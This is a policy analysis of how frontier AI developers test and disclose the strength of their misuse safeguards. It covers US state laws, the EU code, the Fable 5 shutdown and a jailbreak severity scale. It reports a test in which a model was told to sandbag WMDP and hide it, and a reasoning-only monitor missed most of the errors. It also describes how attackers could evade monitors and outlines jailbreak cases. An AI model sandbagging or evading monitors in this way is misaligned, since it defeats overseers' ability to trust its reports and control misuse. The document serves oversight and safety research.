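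Anthropic published no miss rate here either. Because the two policies differ, a fair comparison would cover only tasks that both block, such as writing exploits. One baseline is an internal test without attempts to evade the classifiers, in which they stopped all progress on offensive cyber tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch. The closest thing to a published comparison under attack is that Anthropic's automated attacker had about as much difficulty with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5.

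That result is more reassuring about the safeguards than about the risk. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, has the strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic has released, so each bypass is probably more useful to an attacker. Anthropic still places it in the lower cyber risk category of one of its safety frameworks. In biology, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next risk tier, so it kept the same safeguards. Under any system of tiers, expected harm rises within each tier until a model crosses into the next. The developer can justify this if each tier's safeguards are strong enough for the most capable model that could fall within it. Others could check that claim if the developer published the miss rate the safeguards would need to achieve for such a model.

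### Better monitors and outdated tests

Stronger models can also improve the safeguards. Larger Claude models were much better at assessing their own conversations for misuse, and stronger models make better automated attackers, so developers can find more weaknesses before release. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the computing the attackers needed. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which no customer can see.

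A developer can use its newest model as a monitor before outsiders have access to an equally capable one. But a strong monitor is expensive to run, and if it reads only what a cheaper classifier passes to it, an attacker has to fool only the classifier. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the attacker can communicate with it in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

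Astra's reasoning is also less reliable as evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on WMDP and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. An attacker who had jailbroken Astra could tell it to hide its purpose too. Misuse monitors also read requests and answers, so they would lose only some of their evidence. In another test, Astra secretly worked on maths problems during a coding task, and a monitor that could see everything always noticed.

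Some old tests can no longer measure how much more capable new models are. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so its successor can't score higher even if it is much more dangerous. OpenAI has retired two other cyber tests for this reason. The limits of old tests also affect tests of safeguards. OpenAI used ExploitBench to check whether known cyber jailbreaks could get Astra to produce exploits, but ExploitBench covers only browser flaws. The check could miss a jailbreak that got Astra to help someone move through a company's network.

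Better refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On one test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63%, but 90% if refusals counted as correct answers. The true figure is somewhere in between. A developer that looked only at the 63% might underestimate the model and relax the safeguards that had lowered its score.

### Why OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical"

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model until stricter security was in place, according to Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By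 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough to release it.

OpenAI's argument starts from three catastrophes that the safeguards have to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. OpenAI then cites its attack tests, in which old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits. New searches found more jailbreaks that helped with exploits, and OpenAI added fixes. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see which safeguard layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

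OpenAI also limits what people can do without a jailbreak. Of the tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders. This limit doesn't reduce the harm from a successful jailbreak, because standard users and approved defenders use the same underlying model.

These results are good evidence that Astra's safeguards are stronger than its predecessor's. But the release was justified only if they were stronger by a large enough margin, and OpenAI published no estimate of expected harm and no required miss rate. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist and aims to make them slow to find, but it does not say how slow is acceptable. A fuller internal report informed the decision, and OpenAI says it left details that could help attackers out of the public version. Publishing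 a target for the miss rate, or for the hours an attack should take, would not have given attackers a method.

The argument also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. For biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. A self-spreading exploit has to work only once. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a hardened browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A user attempting this would give the monitors many chances to detect it, unless they divided the work among accounts or made it look like ordinary research. Red teams could measure how often monitors stop attacks of this length before they succeed, which would be more informative than a refusal rate for single prompts.

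### What should trigger a new test

A useful rule from OpenAI's decision in August is to act when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for them to confirm it. But changes can matter even when the product name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's earlier corporate range twice as often as the first version. With ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference, but the later version also solved an industrial range that no model had solved before. AISI once raised a model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the instructions and software around it.

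The table lists changes that should lead to a full retest of the affected part of the system. Developers have no agreed list, so this one is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Change | Why earlier results may not hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version under the same name | Each bypass may do more harm, and probes need retraining | Abilities without safeguards, then attacks on the whole system |
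| Better tools, or more computing per task | The same model can do more | The same, in the product that changed |
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | The boundary has moved | Old and new versions on the same requests, then new attacks |
| Newly permitted task | Attackers may combine it with help from elsewhere | Tasks that remain blocked, with a second model available to the testers |
| New fallback model | Blocked users get better answers | The fallback model's abilities |
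| New method of attack | Earlier failures came from weaker attackers | The live system, using the new method |
| Top score on an ability test | The test can't detect further gains | A harder test, then a new estimate of the required miss rate |

Developers can't hire a red team for every small adjustment. For minor changes, they can rerun known jailbreaks automatically, send a few planted cases through each product, and order a full test if anything gets worse. They should compare the results with both the previous version and the last version that had a full test. Ten updates that each raised the miss rate by a tenth would look harmless individually, but together they would raise it from 1% to 2.6%.

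## What developers must report now, and who receives it

A developer that changes its safeguards can largely decide whether to run new attack tests and whom to tell about the results. As of 6 December 2026, California had a law on frontier models in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets a timetable for testing safeguards after release. The European Union asks for more, and in August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers that don't comply.

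### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company judges whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether they work. The company must review the framework every year, but the review doesn't have to include any testing.

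When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can put in the system card. The law doesn't require it to report a miss rate, the hours a red team spent or a list of the safeguards that were on. Retraining a classifier probably doesn't require a new report, because the law defines a frontier model by its training and leaves each company to explain in its framework which modifications are substantial. On that reading, Anthropic didn't have to publish a new report when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

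Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. No similar regular report covers misuse by customers.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic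 risk, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe an approach that trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. However, they think California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incoming incident reports, to shape how the state manages these risks for years. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

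These two accounts are compatible if California has not yet set up verification. SB 53 itself gives officials no right to test a model or to see a company's attack results on request, although the attorney general could seek such evidence in an investigation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, in the final form set out in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), copies most of SB 53. The Act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which may make vague frameworks harder to defend. Reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers share the cost of running it. This funding could ease the staffing problem that Kolt and colleagues foresaw for government bodies that receive confidential reports.

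The office can also write new rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Even without another law, it could therefore try to make developers report repeat attack tests. Until it does, developers will not have to give New York any more figures on safeguards than they must give California.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, when the duty to have a framework also begins, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take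 no copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. An Illinois official who wants to see the redacted passages would have to persuade the company to share them, because only the auditor has a legal right to the full material.

The audit covers whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the company commits in its framework to a full red-team test every three months, the auditor can check that four tests took place, but there is little to check if it commits only to tests "as appropriate". Either way, the auditor does not have to decide whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worried Brundage and colleagues.

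### Whether a harmless jailbreak is an incident

A jailbreak that causes no harm is not a reportable incident in any of the three states. They share a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
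- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without harm, and it covers deception by the model, not by a person who deceives a classifier. OpenAI would not have to report a universal jailbreak like the one AISI found for GPT-5.5, even if criminals had found it first, unless they used it to cause harm on a very large scale.

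The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A gang that used a jailbreak to steal $10 million would probably not trigger a report. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires that the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a person directs a jailbroken model step by step may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, which targeted about 30 organisations, would probably have fallen outside it too, because nothing suggests that the damage reached those thresholds.

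California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. In all three states, developers must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, says incident reporting in Illinois starts on 1 January 2027.

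In every case the deadline depends on what the developer knows. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

The public will see very little of this, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records requests. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California must begin issuing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because of how "incident" is defined, an annual report could count no incidents even if hundreds of jailbreaks had succeeded.

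### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

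That date held even though the EU postponed other parts of the act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes how an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved some rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay did not affect general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers the models Anthropic released in May 2025 but not Fable 5 or Astra.

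The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This is useful for checking safeguards because a classifier is often part of the product rather than the model, so an office that could look only at the model might miss it.

Most of the relevant developers have chosen to show compliance by signing a voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. The chapter sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of red-team hours.

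Signatories have to keep assessing risk for as long as the model is on the market. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set date or a rise in computing power per task, and monitor the model in use. The code suggests bug bounties, searches of public forums and records of how people break the usage rules. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate further or repeat the full assessment. These rules come much closer than the state laws to requiring developers to retest safeguards, though developers still choose the attacks and the timetable.

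Before release, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report justifying the decision to release the model and describing the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the safeguards' limitations. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This is close to the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results that Bowen and colleagues want governments to see. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless a national security law requires them.

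The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Developers must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, but they can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. That exception fits safeguards badly, because a new method of attack can defeat them even if the model stays the same. The developer would then have to update the report only if it recognised that the new method undermined the report's justification, and it might not recognise this without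 trying the method on its own safeguards.

The code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore publish an exact miss rate that the developer had left out of its summary.

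Jailbreaks that cause no harm are not "serious incidents" under the code, but the AI Office may still learn of them through an updated Model Report. The code's grounds for updating a report include near misses and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. A universal jailbreak that defeats safeguards the developer had described as strong would normally qualify. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and, after approving it, five business days to give the office access to the updated report.

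Incidents that cause harm have fixed reporting deadlines. An initial report is due within two days if a model contributed to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach can qualify even if it costs less than $1 billion or involves a human attacker. If the 2025 campaign against 30 organisations happened now and led to a serious breach, a signatory would have to file an initial report within five days of learning of its model's role. The report should also include any contributing safeguard failures the developer knows of.

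The AI Office can request documents, test models itself, require stronger safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million. But the Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use its formal powers if they fail. It has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

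### The four sets of rules compared

The EU column describes the duties of developers that have signed the code. Developers that have not signed it must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California, in force | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer retest safeguards after release? | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty, but the auditor checks any promise in the framework | Yes in general terms, with no set method or timetable for attacks |
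| Must it report performance figures? | Only a summary of results | Only a summary, unless the office adds rules | Only a summary, in machine-readable form | All relevant test results, but no figure it must measure |
| What does it publish? | Framework and summaries for each new model | The same | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary for managing risk |
| What goes only to officials? | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Full framework, Model Report and incident reports |
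| What may it redact? | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same, including in officials' copies of the audit report | In public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; for officials, almost nothing |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
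| Does a harmless jailbreak count? | No | No | No | Not as an incident, but it may require an updated Model Report |
| Who can verify the developer's claims? | The attorney general, mainly after a tip or complaint | The new office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | An independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office and independent evaluators |

### Voluntary commitments and proposed laws

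Governments also receive information that no law requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to tell the public how they carry out their safety promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share any details they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Bowen and colleagues take a similar position, but under the commitments the company decides what is appropriate.

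In the US, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to get access to major new models before and after release. This access can provide better evidence than any of the state laws require, but a company can stop providing it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds voluntary commitments, including outside audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments' value for checking safeguards will depend on whether those standards include repeated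 attack tests or only require a company to have procedures. If the auditors start on time, they will begin work a year before Illinois requires any.

Congress is considering stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see exact results. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

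### What developers promise in their own frameworks

The state laws depend heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. The median was 21% on the part that covers safeguards, security and other measures to reduce risk.

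Under their standard, a company states in advance how effective its safeguards must be once a model reaches a given level of danger, then keeps checking that they are that effective, even if the model hasn't changed. Such a framework would include the required miss rate that OpenAI left out of its public case for releasing Astra. In practice, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and reserved the right to act "as appropriate".

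The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A developer that runs a bounty all year gets little credit if its framework doesn't commit it to one. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present without assessing their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. But the state laws enforce written promises. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

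Holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to repairing every universal jailbreak within 30 days, and another only to "timely" repairs. If both take 45 days, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second probably hasn't. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, which is one reason California's decision about how detailed frameworks should be is important.

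By the time of the study, some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework, and the EU code requires a log of changes. Neither rule prevents a company from lowering its standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

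Anthropic now reports on safeguards more continuously in other ways. Its February and August 2026 reports revisited safeguards already in use. Developers also publish figures that no state law requires, such as Anthropic's block rates and OpenAI's refusal rates under attack. Either company could replace these figures with a short summary for its next model and probably still comply with SB 53.

### Who has a right to exact figures

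No set of rules adopts the first position in the disclosure debate, that developers should publish exact results. The EU code comes closest to the second, that officials should get exact figures and everyone else a minimum. The three states require developers to publish a minimum but do not give officials the exact figures. In 2028, Illinois will move towards the third position, which relies on independent auditors, but its auditors will check compliance more than performance.

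If a developer never estimates how much misuse its monitors miss, or never tests a retrained classifier against the old one, the Model Report it sends to the AI Office can be complete and still not show whether protection got worse. The office could ask for such a test or run one itself, but only if it knew that the classifier had changed.

In the US, nobody outside the company has a routine legal right to see exact results for its safeguards against misuse by customers. CAISI sees some of these results by agreement, and the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord may see more. A developer that sells nothing in the EU and has signed no such agreement can keep all its exact results private, at least until the first Illinois audits in 2028.

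## What the Fable 5 shutdown showed about disclosure to governments

US officials have no routine legal right to see how well a developer's safeguards work, but they can act on what they hear. In June 2026, a US order based at least partly on one privately reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

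### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to provide information that its cyber safeguards were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day.

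On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed with a letter just after 5 p.m. in Washington. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company already kept out foreign adversaries, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) points out, so the order mostly affected citizens of friendly countries. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

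Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, but over the next two weeks the company, the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence together, and government testers tried both the original safeguards and a repaired version. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

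### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes him accusing the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

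In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to several of Fox Business' sources, the government had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

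In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

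These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If officials asked for a repair and Amodei replied that the problem was minor, the officials could have taken his answer as a refusal. Anthropic could hardly repair a problem that officials had described only in outline. But it may have known more than officials told it, because Amazon had already reported the finding to the company.

Press reports also disagree about what prompted the order. Most point to Jassy's warning. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish why they suspected this. The Washington Examiner describes a suspicion that such a group had gained access to Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

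The Washington Post traced the order to an earlier quarrel, which Herrera and Nolan summarise. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

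If the jailbreak was the real reason for the order, the order was only as sound as the evidence about the jailbreak. If, as also reported, officials were mainly worried about who already had Mythos 5, no repair to Fable 5's safeguards could have satisfied them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. The public therefore had to rely on leaks and on what each side chose to say.

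### What the Amazon researchers obtained

By 30 June, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and said that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then tried the same problems on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who signed the open letter calling for Fable 5's return, had seen some of the research. She told CyberScoop that it showed only the "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day, not a bypass.

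The exploit code is harder to dismiss. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. They should allow debugging and the repair of simple flaws. As part of the safety margin, they block many requests to find flaws that other models can also find. Exploit development, however, is in a category that Anthropic aims to block because of its high potential for harm, even though security professionals do it every day. An official could therefore reasonably call the demonstration a safeguard failure, and Anthropic could reasonably reply that the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

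Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could produce the answers in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 with a harder target, which is what the officials' claim about "full cyber abilities" concerns. Using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 in 50 of Anthropic's Firefox exploit trials could have settled this. About four working exploits, as many as Opus 4.8 would produce, would have supported Anthropic, while about 44, as many as Mythos 5 would produce, would have supported the officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't list the tasks Anthropic tried, and neither side appears to have published results from such a test.

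Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether it tried variations. If the classifier let 1% through and each try were independent, someone who repeated the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

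Anthropic also did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, only that it flags routine coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the company inconvenienced programmers to close a gap that endangered nobody. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, officials would have needed the classifier's false positive rate and a measure of what the jailbreak let users do.

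### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic also reported that researchers from CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic described their view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department restricted the model.

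Anthropic gave no miss rate, number of hours or list of tasks to explain the phrase, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published a statement of its own. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that administration officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which may be why it said nothing. Lutnick's public comment was no more specific. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

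A verdict reported without figures is easy to overstate. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an otherwise careful analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic had said only that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them strong. CAISI may well have confirmed the figure too, but readers can't check.

FAR.AI published the first independent figures four weeks after Fable 5 returned. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost to jailbreak each reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and put the cost of one above $14,000. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford $14,000, though the true cost could be much higher. Readers can dispute the $14,000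 figure or use it in a risk estimate, which they can't do with a description like "extraordinarily strong".

Outsiders also struggle to check claims about the models' capabilities, and any estimate of a jailbreak's severity depends on those capabilities. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because these relied on Anthropic's internal tests or large computing budgets. The analysis adds that this problem is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more about its model comparisons than OpenAI or Google.

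### A severity scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a shared way to rate jailbreaks. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. SecurityBrief UK covered the scale's publication on 3 July. CNAS had proposed similar measures a week earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
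|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unlocks? | Capability gain, compared with tools attackers already have | Unlocks, from abilities already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality, from one prompt to many prompts across several fields |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth, from a single answer to long work by an agent |
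| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion, from one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy |

CNAS's extra axis would have been useful for AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks. Anthropic's scale would have to reflect that difference indirectly, for example through a lower score for capability gain. However, Anthropic's scale separates hacking expertise from skill with language models, which CNAS's doesn't. A jailbreak could provide hacking help that even experts would value but take great skill with language models to use, or it could be easy to use but offer experts little.

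Assessors rate a jailbreak by scoring it on each of Anthropic's axes and adding the scores. The total determines its level, from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. For every other jailbreak, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if one answer was dangerous enough on its own, such as one revealing a previously undiscovered critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak became much worse when combined with another open weakness.

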